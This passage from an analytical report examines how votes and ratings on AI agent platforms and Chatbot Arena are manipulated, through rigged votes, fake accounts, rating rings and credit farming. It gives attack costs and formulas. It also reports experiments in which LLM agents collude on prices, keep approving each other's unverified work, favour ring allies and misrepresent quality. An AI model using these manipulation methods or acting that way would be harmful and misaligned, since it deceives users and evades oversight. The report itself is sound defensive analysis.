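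If an agent upvotes a post that it has already upvoted, Moltbook cancels the earlier vote. An agent that upvotes a post on every visit is therefore counted after its first and third visits but not after its second and fourth. Since agents return often and may not remember earlier visits, the vote total partly depends on when someone looks at it.

### Agents, scripts and people

Ning Li found that four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments on Moltbook (32.4 per cent). Of their comments with a usable timestamp, 99.8 per cent appeared on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which strongly suggests that one operator was running the accounts with a script.

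Three of these four accounts also wrote three of the four giant posts in Zhang and colleagues' data. This weakens one of that paper's main findings, that posts containing attacks averaged 309 points, against 51 for normal posts. The paper's detector flagged 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined, so the attack posts had at most 4.9 million points in total. The four giant posts account for more than half of that, so the average mostly reflects a few scores that cannot be genuine, though agents may still prefer such material.

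The same problem affects claims about agents' interests. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, found that posts about identity and philosophy drew more engagement than technical ones. It also found scripted bursts of up to about 5,000 posts in a minute, and its data include the day of the comment flood. Even without scripts, people write the files that set an agent's personality and posting rules, so an agent's posts about philosophy may reflect its operator's interests.

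To separate autonomous agents from human-driven ones, Ning Li measured how regularly each agent posted. An agent that follows a timer should post at steady intervals unless a person also prompts it. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average. Of 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent scored below 0.5 and looked autonomous, 36.8 per cent scored above 1.0 and looked human-driven, and the rest were unclear. After a 44-hour shutdown forced operators to log their agents in again, 88 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing.

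That result supports the method less strongly than it seems to, because the shutdown itself put a long gap in the record of any agent that posted both before and after it. Scripts can also post irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents posted in uneven bursts, often less than a second apart, which no person could do by hand. The method classifies authors, not voters, so it can't show which upvotes came from agents acting on their own.

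### How few votes can move a rank

On Moltbook, where the average post has 2.4 upvotes, three friendly accounts can put a post above average. One of Zenity's own posts collected 35 upvotes, of which 14 came from accounts that Zenity controlled. Researchers have studied the effect of rigged votes more carefully on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where people vote on language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits a rating R to every model so that the ratings match the results as closely as possible:

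P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of the time, but one with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4 per cent, so small leads are easily reversed. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for the most influential votes and found that removing two out of 57,477 changed the top model. When language models did the judging, removing nine out of 49,938 was enough.

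An attacker can add votes but can't remove them. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that hiding the models' names gives little protection, because a simple program could recognise a chosen model from the words in its answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy. They then simulated rigged voting using 1.7 million past votes. Moving one of the top five models up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes. Raising the lowest-ranked model they considered by four places took only 381, because models near the bottom had fewer votes.

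These vote totals leave out most of the attacker's work, because the site picks models at random and the attacker has to enter many prompts before the target model appears. Moving the second-ranked model to first took 696 votes, which required 45,000 prompts.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting in contests that don't include it, because the site calculates all the ratings together. Suppose a model called Target has beaten a model called Ally in 64 per cent of their contests, which puts Target about 100 points above Ally. If the attacker votes for Ally against other models, Ally's rating rises. Target's record against Ally hasn't changed, so the best fit now gives Target a higher rating as well. The attacker can also vote against the model just above Target whenever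 that model appears.

In simulations with 20,000 new votes, this method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the chosen model. The chosen model still rose five or six places when it never appeared. Min and colleagues state in their summary that "hundreds" of votes can improve a ranking, but their main tests used 20,000. They also count every contest as a vote, while Huang and colleagues count only contests in which the program recognised the chosen model, so "hundreds" and "about a thousand" are not directly comparable.

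### Defences, and votes that need no rigging

Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers and divided the cost of an attack into parts that a platform can raise:

cost = accounts needed × cost per account + actions × cost per action + cost of recognising the model

They estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences, with nearly all of the money going to the recognition program. If the site limited each account to 100 prompts, the attack that needs 45,000 prompts would take 450 accounts. Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for suspicious users, and its developers were adding logins and further tests to block bots. They knew of no real attempt to rig the ranking.

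Looking for odd voting patterns catches attackers who vote at random on the models they don't care about, but attackers can look normal by following the published ranking on those models. Huang and colleagues found that publishing slightly false ratings would expose such attackers but make the leaderboard less accurate. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results. Even with the strictest version of this rule, the attacker still gained six or seven places. Such a rule also discards honest votes for a model that is better than its record.

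As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* required at least 1,000 votes before a model could join the leaderboard. Arena also publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results. An agent platform could easily do the same, but a minimum of 1,000 votes would exclude almost everything on ClawHub, where most skills have no stars.

Honest votes can also mislead. In 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned to appeal to human voters, on LMArena, where it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes. LMArena now requires developers to confirm in writing that any model they test before release is identical to the one they intend to publish. This protects users from a switch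 between versions, but a developer can still release a model that pleases voters without being more useful.

### Why ratings drift to the top

In marketplaces where people rate each other, scores tend to bunch near the maximum even without fraud. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers (2015) found in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb, Where Every Stay Is Above Average* that nearly 95 per cent of properties on the home-rental site had an average rating of 4.5 or 5 stars, and almost none had less than 3.5. Hotels on the review site TripAdvisor averaged only 3.8 stars. A guest could use Airbnb's ratings to avoid a few very bad properties but could hardly use them to rank the rest.

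Fear of retaliation is one cause of inflated ratings. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Politeness is another cause, and it is harder to regulate. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden argue that raters don't want to harm the person they are rating, so they give an above-average score. This raises the average, and the next rater has to give a higher score to be equally kind.

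Moltbook agents are at least as generous, with 163 upvotes on posts for every downvote. The ten authors with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. This may be partly because the agents' instructions encouraged upvoting more than downvoting. The models themselves may also contribute, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents kept their flattering tone through all six changes to the instructions.

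Chatbot Arena avoids this kind of inflation by having voters choose between two answers, so a vote for one model counts against another. An agent platform could have voters choose between two fixes for the same error. The voter would have to run both, which takes twice the work of trying one and far more than upvoting a description.

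## Fake identities and rating rings

Even honest votes lose much of their value when the voters think alike. If one operator casts all the votes, they add no independent judgement. Most agent platforms make a new account free or nearly free, so an operator who wants ten upvotes can register ten agents. Separate companies can get a similar result by agreeing to praise each other.

### Sybil identities and cheap pseudonyms

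The term "Sybil" comes from *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, and refers to a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Douceur studied computer networks that depend on having many independent members, such as those that store spare copies of a file with several members. He argued that unless a central authority vouches for each identity, one party can nearly always pose as many members. A network can limit this by making every member solve a puzzle at the same time, but a party with more computers can still support more identities.

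The harm depends on how many fake raters there are. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) simulated a rating system in which some agents gave honest peers a score of zero. These slanderers did almost no damage while they were a minority, because honest ratings outweighed theirs, but the system failed sharply once they were no longer a minority. If accounts are free, an attacker can create enough of them to outnumber the honest raters.

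Free accounts also help an operator escape a bad record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). A cheat whose rating has collapsed can come back under a new name, so a community gains little by treating known cheats worse than newcomers. It has to distrust all newcomers instead, including honest ones, until they have built a record. Friedman and Resnick showed that this distrust is hard to avoid while names are free. They suggested charging for entry, or giving each person a single identity that cannot be replaced.

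New EvoMap accounts start with a reputation of 50. A publisher whose reputation has fallen to 20, which is too low for promotion, would therefore do better to open a new account than to earn back the missing points, unless EvoMap recognises the operator.

People also behave worse when they are about to leave a market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44 per cent before they exit. A seller who can return under a new name has even less reason to protect the old one's reputation.

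In their analysis of skill security, Li and colleagues describe a campaign on ClawHub that investigators had traced to twelve publisher accounts by 5 February 2026. The accounts had published at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from a single account. The attackers imitated popular skills and inflated their own downloads and ratings to rank above the originals. Before the attack, nothing distinguished the twelve accounts from those of honest newcomers.

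### The people behind Moltbook's agents

On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open to the public. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site advertised 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook didn't limit how fast anyone could register agents, and it had no way to tell an agent from a person using a script.

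A typical owner may have run far fewer than 88 agents. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a study of coordination on Moltbook, explains that the site also has agents that no human has claimed. If the 1.5 million included these, a few scripts could have created most of the total while the typical owner ran one agent. Researchers had recorded only about 27,000 agents by early February, so most of the registered agents had not posted, but agents can vote without posting.

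Moltbook's early votes are also in doubt because outsiders could change the site's open database, as well as read it, until 1 February. Wiz proved this by altering a live post, and warns that nobody can be sure of the posts, votes and karma from that period. Tampering may explain some of the vote totals that were too large for the number of agents on the site.

Zhang and colleagues found clusters of puppet accounts on Moltbook. Families of agents with similar names, such as FloClaw and xmolt, appeared in these clusters and also promoted cryptocurrency tokens, which suggests that a few operators each ran many agents. Posts about cryptocurrency got lower scores than others, so voting worked against them to some extent, but 55.5 per cent of all posts still contained a cryptocurrency keyword.

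### Who may rate whom under ERC-8004

Fake raters are easier to see in the ERC-8004 registries, because the blockchain publicly records every rating and the payments that set up each rater's account. An agent's owner and operators are not allowed to rate it, but anyone else can do so without hiring the agent, paying a deposit or registering.

Xiong and colleagues point out that the ban applies to account addresses, not people. An owner can open a second account, send it enough currency to cover the fee and rate the agent from there. The registry also doesn't limit repeat ratings, and on Base, one account rated the same agent 1,181 times.

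The registry also doesn't check what a number means. Many reviewers use a scale from 0 to 100, but on Ethereum some ratings tagged "review" use 0 to 5. On Base, 730 records with values above 100 give an agent's revenue. The registry's summary function returns a plain average of whichever records the reader selects, so it can count a 5 out of 5 the same as a 5 out of 100.

### The cost of crossing a threshold

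Suppose a client's software hires only agents with an average score of at least t. An agent has n ratings with a mean of m, which is below t, and the highest possible rating is vmax. Its ratings add up to nm. If someone adds k ratings at the maximum, the agent crosses the threshold when

(nm + k × vmax) / (n + k) ≥ t

Multiplying both sides by n + k and collecting the terms in k gives k(vmax − t) ≥ n(t − m). Since k must be a whole number,

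k = n(t − m) / (vmax − t), rounded up

Suppose the web shop's repair agent now sells its services and has 10 ratings with a mean of 84 out of 100. Six perfect ratings would raise its mean to (840 + 600) / 16 = 90. At the median fee per rating, those six would cost a total of 33 cents on Ethereum or less than 2 cents on Base. Raising the mean from 84 to 95 would take 22 perfect ratings.

A longer record gives more protection. With 100 ratings and the same mean, the agent would need 60 perfect ratings to reach 90. But rated agents average only 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to ratings that appeared to use a 0 to 100 scale. On each chain, the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

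The median cost of crossing 90 was therefore the fee for one rating: $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. To estimate what an attacker might gain on Base, Xiong and colleagues added up the payments each agent had received through x402, a payment protocol for software. Among agents with at least one attributable payment, the median total was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median total is 259 times the cost of a rating on Base, so an operator would break even if one in every 259 forged ratings brought in an extra 70 cents of profit.

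This comparison is rough because an agent's past income is not what a forged rating would earn, and the figures leave out payments into wallets shared by several agents and payments through an escrow service. These omissions understate agents' income, so they don't weaken the conclusion that forging a rating is cheap. But a forger typically had little to gain as of May 2026, when most paid agents had earned less than a dollar.

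The formula assumes that nobody can give a rating above 100, but the registry accepts numbers with up to 38 zeros. A single rating of (n + 1)t − nm can therefore move the mean to any target t. Raising the repair agent's mean to 90 takes one rating of 11 × 90 − 840 = 150. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would also reduce that mean to zero. A client can easily filter out such numbers, but an extra rating of 100 looks like one from any other satisfied customer.

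### Reviewers with a common funder

A new blockchain account needs some currency before it can pay its first fee, and the ledger records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced the first funder of every reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared a first funder, directly or through another reviewer. They also linked groups across the three chains when the same address funded them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
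|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no stated evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Accounts with the same funder don't necessarily have the same owner. Two strangers who buy currency from the same exchange may both receive it from the exchange's own account. Some platforms also pay their users' first fees, and services called faucets give small amounts to newcomers. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), but they don't describe a filter for exchanges, faucets or platforms that pay fees, all of which can use ordinary accounts. The flagged share may therefore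 include many unrelated users, particularly on Base, which had 3,073 reviewers.

Platforms that act for many people are common in these registries. An account associated with one of them, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 on to different addresses. If a platform like this also funded its users' accounts, the method would treat those accounts as one group. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), which proposes a way to limit what clients can lose to fake identities, uses the more careful phrase "candidate coordinated campaigns" for the flagged groups.

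The payment records raise a similar doubt. On Base, 669 ratings cite an x402 payment that exists on the blockchain. Of the 770 ratings that claim any proof of payment, the method left only 57 unflagged, so it must have flagged at least 612 of the 669. Those ratings may come from real customers whom the method flagged by mistake. They may also come from operators paying their own agents, or from reviewers citing somebody else's payment, since the registry doesn't check the claim.

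The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers, who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents and gave a score of 70 nearly three quarters of the time. This group behaved like one automated process and produced about 74 per cent of the ratings on the chain, so most of the ratings there are suspect even if every other flagged reviewer was innocent. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with a common funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89 per cent of these were perfect scores.

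The method can also miss coordinated reviewers. On Base, a smart contract funded 80 accounts for the same operator. Each account gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and all but one of the accounts then became inactive. The test for common funders excludes smart contracts, so it would not have linked the accounts through this one. An operator could also avoid the test by funding each account from a different source. The percentages in the table are therefore neither a reliable maximum nor a reliable minimum.

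The evidence of real interactions is similarly incomplete. Reviewers can attach a file that cites a payment or a task, and almost none did. A genuine customer might not bother, so Xiong and colleagues looked for payments that reviewers had not mentioned. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the type of transfer that x402 payments use, to any recipient. Some of the rest may have paid in another way or used a free service, but a client cannot tell them from reviewers who never tried the agent.

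The flagged ratings affected scores differently on each blockchain. Among agents with both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed it on Base. The Ethereum pattern looks commercial because the effect there was largest, at 15.9 points, for agents that offered a service, the only ones a client could hire.

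The lower scores on BNB Smart Chain could be sabotage by rivals, but a simpler explanation is that a script gave most agents a 70 while other reviewers gave higher scores. Such a script would lower the average whatever its purpose. The comparison covers only 154 of the 3,510 affected agents on that chain, because the others had no ratings left to compare. On Base, flagged reviewers rated thousands of agents that had not published a registration file. Those ratings are very unlikely to have brought in customers, so some operators may have wanted only to look active.

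### Rings of real parties

Suppose the company behind the repair agent and a company that sells translations agree to rate each other's agents 100. Each has its own staff, bank account and customers, so tracing their funders would not expose the agreement. They can also buy a small job from each other, so that a genuine payment backs each rating.

Honest businesses also produce this pattern when they buy from each other and are both satisfied. If 200 honest pairs and 20 colluding pairs rate each other, a platform that deletes all reciprocal ratings will delete those of ten honest pairs for every colluding pair. Larger rings can avoid reciprocal ratings. If A rates B, B rates C and C rates A, no two companies have rated each other. Without any fake accounts, a ring of seven can give each member six perfect ratings, which is as many as the repair agent needed to reach 90.

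Timing is a possible but weak clue to coordination. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for Moltbook posts that several agents had commented on or upvoted within a short time of each other, soon after publication. These posts had 243 per cent more exposure than similar posts, measured by how often they appeared in saved copies of the feed. The gap doesn't show that coordination caused the exposure, because an interesting post attracts both attention and quick reactions. Moltbook agents also check the feed on a timer, so some will react at about the same time without coordinating. The researchers warn that honest groups can look the same and that nobody has confirmed which episodes were manipulation.

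The study's larger figure, 506 per cent more early engagement, is less informative because a post counted as coordinated only if several agents engaged with it early. Part of the difference therefore comes from the definition.

Rings benefit greatly when members can choose whom they rate. Computer-science conferences have reported reviewers colluding to accept each other's papers. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) simulated a conference with 10,000 reviewers, four per paper, and a ring of 20 members. When the conference assigned papers at random, ring members rarely met, and their inflated scores got only 0.24 per cent of the ring's papers accepted. When it granted 30 per cent of their requests to review each other, the figure rose to 71 per cent.

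Each author in the ring has 19 allies. If each ally's request succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the chance that none succeeds is 0.7 to the power of 19, or about one in 900. A larger pool of reviewers doesn't reduce the ring's chances, because allies no longer have to be matched by luck. Agent platforms such as Moltbook and ERC-8004 are even more exposed, because raters there choose what to rate, so members of a ring can always rate each other.

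### Collusion without instructions

An operator can tell its agents to join a ring. Agents might also start colluding on their own if trading favours benefits them. The experiments closest to this question are mostly about prices, where sellers collude by keeping prices high instead of undercutting each other, much as agents in a ring trade good ratings.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave agents competing products to sell and told each one to maximise its own long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation. The agents could not talk to each other. Prices settled 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. When one of two sellers cared mainly about immediate profit, prices were only 10 per cent above the competitive level. On this evidence, unspoken collusion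 is a real risk in small groups of similar agents but much less likely among thousands of strangers.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues, in which agents also reached high prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Agents can collude more directly when they can communicate. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), sellers that could message each other agreed to raise prices, although their instructions didn't mention colluding.

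An experiment on checking work comes closer to ratings. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had come to approve each other's unverified work under a rule they could not satisfy and rewards that favoured approval. After being told the rewards had stopped, they still approved unverified work in 56 to 100 per cent of episodes, depending on the model, whereas pairs that had never received rewards never did. This suggests that mutual approval may continue after a platform stops rewarding it.

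Li, Li and colleagues also ran their conference with language-model agents, some of them in rings of five. Ring members gave an ally's paper the top score in 83 to 100 per cent of the cases where they could. Ring members built on one model, DeepSeek, also marked down outsiders' papers in at least 75 per cent of cases, against at most 20 per cent for reviewers outside the rings. Some of this marking down served the ring's shared goal of getting papers accepted. But when the researchers told members that only their own papers counted, DeepSeek members still marked down outsiders 39 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent for other reviewers. The gap was in the same direction but smaller for agents built on a second model, Qwen.

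The researchers placed these agents in groups and listed favouring an ally as an option, so the experiment measures how readily agents use such an opportunity, not whether they would invent rings themselves. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested a similar willingness by offering agents secret tools for colluding. Some agents accepted tools they acknowledged were unfair, and an agent that refused a tool described as unfair might accept the same tool without that description.

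Agents can abuse a rating system without partners. In the simulated market that Lei and colleagues built, sellers running on GPT-4o knew the true quality of their goods, and buyers could respond to a false description only with a bad rating. The sellers misrepresented quality without being told to deceive. None of these experiments showed agents forming a rating ring on a public platform by themselves, but they do suggest that most models will cooperate with an operator who sets one up.

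### Fake reviews on Amazon

Human sellers have bought fake reviews on a large scale for years. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were looking for reviewers in private Facebook groups. These groups averaged about 16,000 members. A recruit would buy the product, post a five-star review and then get a refund from the seller.

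The products' ratings, number of reviews and sales rose while the sellers used fake reviews. After the sellers stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. This suggests many sellers were using fake reviews to hide poor quality rather than to help good products attract their first buyers. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but typically after more than 100 days, when the sellers had already benefited.

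The recruits actually bought the products, so they would have passed a proof-of-purchase check. An agent's owner could get around a rule that only paying clients may rate the agent in the same way, by returning their money through another account. The rule would still make cheating more expensive. An Amazon seller loses the product and the marketplace's commission on each fake review. If that comes to $10, the same amount would pay for about 3,700 ratings on Base.

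### Injected profiles in recommender systems

Fake accounts can do more damage when a system gives extra weight to people who seem similar to the user. For example, collaborative filtering, a common way to recommend films or products, predicts your rating of a new item from the ratings of users whose past ratings are closest to yours. An attacker can add fake profiles that rate popular items much as ordinary users do and give the target item the highest score.

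Suppose a recommender system predicts a user's rating of a film by averaging the ratings of the 20 most similar users, and the real users among them give a bad film 2 out of 5. If eight of the 20 are fake profiles that give it 5, the prediction rises from 2 to (12 × 2 + 8 × 5) / 20 = 3.2. The attacker may not need many accounts. Researchers often test these attacks on MovieLens, a set of film ratings. Its best-known version has 943 users, so an attack equal to 3 per cent of them takes only 28 profiles. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Shyong Lam and John Riedl found that systems that compare users were easier to manipulate than systems that compare items.

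ERC-8004 could develop the same weakness. Its designers expect clients to decide which reviewers to count, and a sensible client might trust those whose past ratings match its own experience. An operator could then have a fake reviewer rate 50 well-known agents accurately before giving the operator's own agent a score of 100. At the median fee on Base, those 51 ratings would cost about 14 cents.

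## Combined scores and payment for contributions

An operator can invent a confidence value, fetch its own fix or register ten friendly voters. Combining these signals may make them more reliable, because a cheat has to fake several at once. Later signals may also correct earlier ones, as EvoMap argues for its combined score, the GDI: "community voting and usage feedback provide correction mechanisms". The GDI is a weighted sum of four parts: intrinsic, usage, social and freshness. Both benefits depend on how independent these parts are and on how many items are ever fetched or voted on.

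### One action can raise several parts

The GDI adds its parts together, so a high value in one makes up for a zero in another. A cheat can inflate the easiest part and ignore the rest. A platform could prevent this by requiring a minimum value for every part. EvoMap does not require another agent to use a candidate before it is promoted, and it could not, because candidates are hidden from other agents.

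The parts of the score also overlap. Freshness depends on the time since the last fetch, vote or verification, so one fetch from a friendly account both adds to usage and renews freshness. EvoMap doesn't distinguish upvotes from downvotes when measuring freshness, so even a downvote may renew it. The social part includes the completeness of the uploaded bundle, which the author controls.

The GDI also counts towards other scores, including the publisher's reputation, which itself counts towards the intrinsic score. In the Arena, where EvoMap runs contests between Capsules, the GDI makes up 25 per cent of the result. An author who inflates the self-reported fields once can therefore benefit in several scores.

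### Stated weight and real influence

The weight of each part of a combined score determines how many points that part can add. How much a part affects the ranking also depends on how much the items differ on it. The table applies the published weights to three hypothetical items that no agent has used yet.

| Item | Intrinsic (max. 35) | Usage (max. 30) | Social (max. 20) | Freshness (max. 15) | Total |
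|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working fix, brief description | 17.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 14.4 | 34.4 |
| Working fix, fuller description | 21.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 14.1 | 37.6 |
| Filler, inflated description | 22.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 14.4 | 39.3 |
| Largest difference | 4.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

Usage and social signals make up half of the stated weight, but they can't affect the order because all three items have the same values for them. Doubling the weight on usage wouldn't change any total. Freshness differs by 0.3 points, too little to close any gap between totals, so the intrinsic part alone determines the order.

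If other agents then used the first fix enough to raise its usage score from 0 to 0.2 out of 1, the fix would gain 6 points and move from last place to first. The weight on usage can correct the ranking, but only after someone has used a contribution.

### What determines EvoMap's scores

Ye and colleagues found that agents had never called 98 per cent of the items on EvoMap. They also found that 99 per cent of items scored below 0.1 on the usage part of the GDI, and that 99 per cent had no votes. They conclude that the GDI "collapses into a one-dimensional metric dominated by the Intrinsic component". Five of the six terms in that component are self-reported.

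An item's freshness score falls over time, so age can matter as much as any single self-reported field. Usage may also decide the order among the 2 per cent of items that agents call, since it can add as many as 30 points, while the best forged metadata in the researchers' experiment scored only 16 points more than the worst. For all other items, the score depends mostly on the author's description and the item's age, neither of which shows whether a fix works.

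Ye and colleagues also ran a regression, which looks for the weights that best reproduce the overall scores from the four parts.

| Part | Published weight | Refitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Usage | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Social | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Freshness | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The refitted formula also subtracts a constant of 1.38 points. It accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in scores, which is good evidence that the Hub uses something close to the published formula. The close fit doesn't show that the score tracks quality, because the Hub computes the total from those same parts. The collapse comes from the lack of variation in the parts rather than from the refitted weights, since usage keeps almost all of its weight.

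The lower weights for social signals and freshness are hard to interpret. When one part of the score is almost the same for every item, a regression can't easily separate its weight from the constant. The estimate then depends on the few unusual items, and if the Hub treats those differently, for example with diminishing returns, the fitted weight will be wrong. EvoMap also keeps two versions of the score, a cautious lower estimate for ranking and promotion and an average for display. A regression that combined the lower estimate of the total with average values for the parts could give weights that differ from the formula's, even if the Hub followed the formula exactly.

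The forgery experiment gives a cleaner check on the intrinsic weight because the researchers changed only the self-reported fields. Subtracting 35 times the intrinsic score from the overall score leaves about 17.5 points in every setting, so the weight of 0.35 is right and the other three parts were constant. A similar new item that only just met the intrinsic minimum would get about 31.5 points, so the threshold of 25 adds no further barrier in practice.

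The Hub may not enforce even that minimum. Ye and colleagues write that they read the scores after promotion. If they did so in every setting, the Hub promoted items that scored 23.9 and also fell short on confidence, success streak and intrinsic score. But they may have read those scores while the items were still candidates.

Agents on EvoMap also compete for bounties, which are rewards that users offer for solving a particular problem. EvoMap uses the GDI as one input when it picks the winner, so winning answers would tend to have higher scores even if the GDI measured nothing useful. Winning answers had a median score of 38.7, compared with 35.5 for the others, but this difference is weak evidence for Ye and colleagues' suggestion that the GDI may reflect problem-solving ability.

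### Twenty credits for a promotion

EvoMap both ranks and pays authors. According to Ye and colleagues, an author earns 20 credits when an item is promoted, then more each time the item is called, with the amount depending on the item's score.

| Overall score | Credits per call | Calls needed to earn 20 credits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or less | 0 | Impossible |
| 21–40 | 2 | 10 |
| 41–60 | 5 | 4 |
| 61–80 | 8 | 3 |
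| Over 80 | 12 | 2 |

Most of the forged items scored between 21 and 40, a range in which one promotion pays as much as ten calls. The guide for agents on ClawHub lists a flat rate of 5 credits per fetch, so EvoMap may have used different rates at different times.

EvoMap also charges a fee for publishing, which it calls a carbon tax. In its examples, an excellent publisher pays 1 credit per item, an average one pays 2 and a poor one pays 6. An average publisher who uploads 100 items therefore pays 200 credits, which is what EvoMap gives a new agent to start with. If 75 of the items win promotion, the average rate across the platform, the publisher receives 1,500 credits and makes a profit of 1,300, or 13 per upload, even if none of the items is ever called.

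At this fee, mass publication is profitable if more than 10 per cent of items are promoted. At the highest fee, the threshold is 30 per cent. The fee falls as a publisher's promotion rate and average GDI rise, so a publisher whose filler is promoted pays less for the next batch. In its marketplace guide, EvoMap describes listing as free, with a commission on earnings. Under those terms, the profit would be slightly larger.

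EvoMap's one direct defence is to withhold the 20 credits from items that are too similar to existing ones. This makes it harder to earn credits from copies, but an author can still earn them with useless items that differ from each other.

These sums leave out the cost of running a language model to write the items. They also treat credits as valuable, which is only partly true. According to EvoMap's *Credits & Billing Explained*, only verified creators who have earned credits through marketplace sales and bounties can withdraw cash. Credits from promotions may never be convertible to cash, although they can be spent on the platform's services.

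### Who collects the credits

Ye and colleagues report that the top 10 per cent of agents hold 82.1 per cent of all promoted items. They also give an average of 228 items per agent. This average can't cover all 128,054 agents, who would average only about nine promoted items each. It would fit a group of roughly 5,200 agents that publish. If the top 10 per cent comes from the same group, about 520 agents hold nearly a million promoted items, or around 1,900 each.

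A few prolific and honest agents could produce the same pattern, so the researchers also looked at what operators write about the platform. They collected about 1,000 posts from an online community on the messaging service Lark and read about 500 relevant ones by hand. Credit farming, or publishing mainly to collect credits, was one of five recurring themes. One operator described a setup in which one AI produces items and another reviews and publishes them. Another complained that only two of 99 successful runs ended in publication. The researchers don't say how many posts covered each theme, so we know that some operators farm credits but not how many.

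EvoMap's example figures suggest that agents get more credits from reuse than from publishing. *Homepage Data Explained* lists 326,600 promoted Capsules and 15.7 million fetches. At 20 credits per promotion and 2 per fetch, that comes to about 6.5 million credits for promotions and 31 million for fetches, if EvoMap paid for every fetch. Ye and colleagues conclude that agents get most of their credits by publishing and that reuse matters less, but their data contain no record of these payments.

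However, the fetch payments would go to few authors. Only 19 per cent of agents have an item that anybody has ever called, and of the two rewards, the other 81 per cent can only have earned promotion. Payment per call doesn't discourage mass publication either. Called items on unusual topics averaged 247 calls, worth 494 credits at the lowest paid rate, and each extra upload takes little effort and could earn a similar amount.

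Bounties reward something closer to usefulness. As EvoMap's *Bounties* explains, agents answer for free, and credits change hands only when an answer wins, with the platform taking a 15 per cent commission. But bounties pay badly for the effort. Ye and colleagues counted 123,246 submissions for 92,414 bounties, of which 18 per cent were resolved, so about one submission in seven won. Only 55 per cent of resolved bounties offered any credits, and the median reward among those was 80, or 68 after commission. That is about 5 credits per submission, compared with 13 for uploading filler, though the estimate is rough because it uses the median reward instead of the average. An answer can also earn the promotion reward, but it takes more work than filler.

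New agents on EvoMap start with a reputation of 50, so they can't take bounties of 10 credits or more, which require 65. Under EvoMap's published formula, about fifteen promoted items with ordinary scores and no rejections would be enough to reach 65, even if nobody ever used the items.

### When pay covers only one of two tasks

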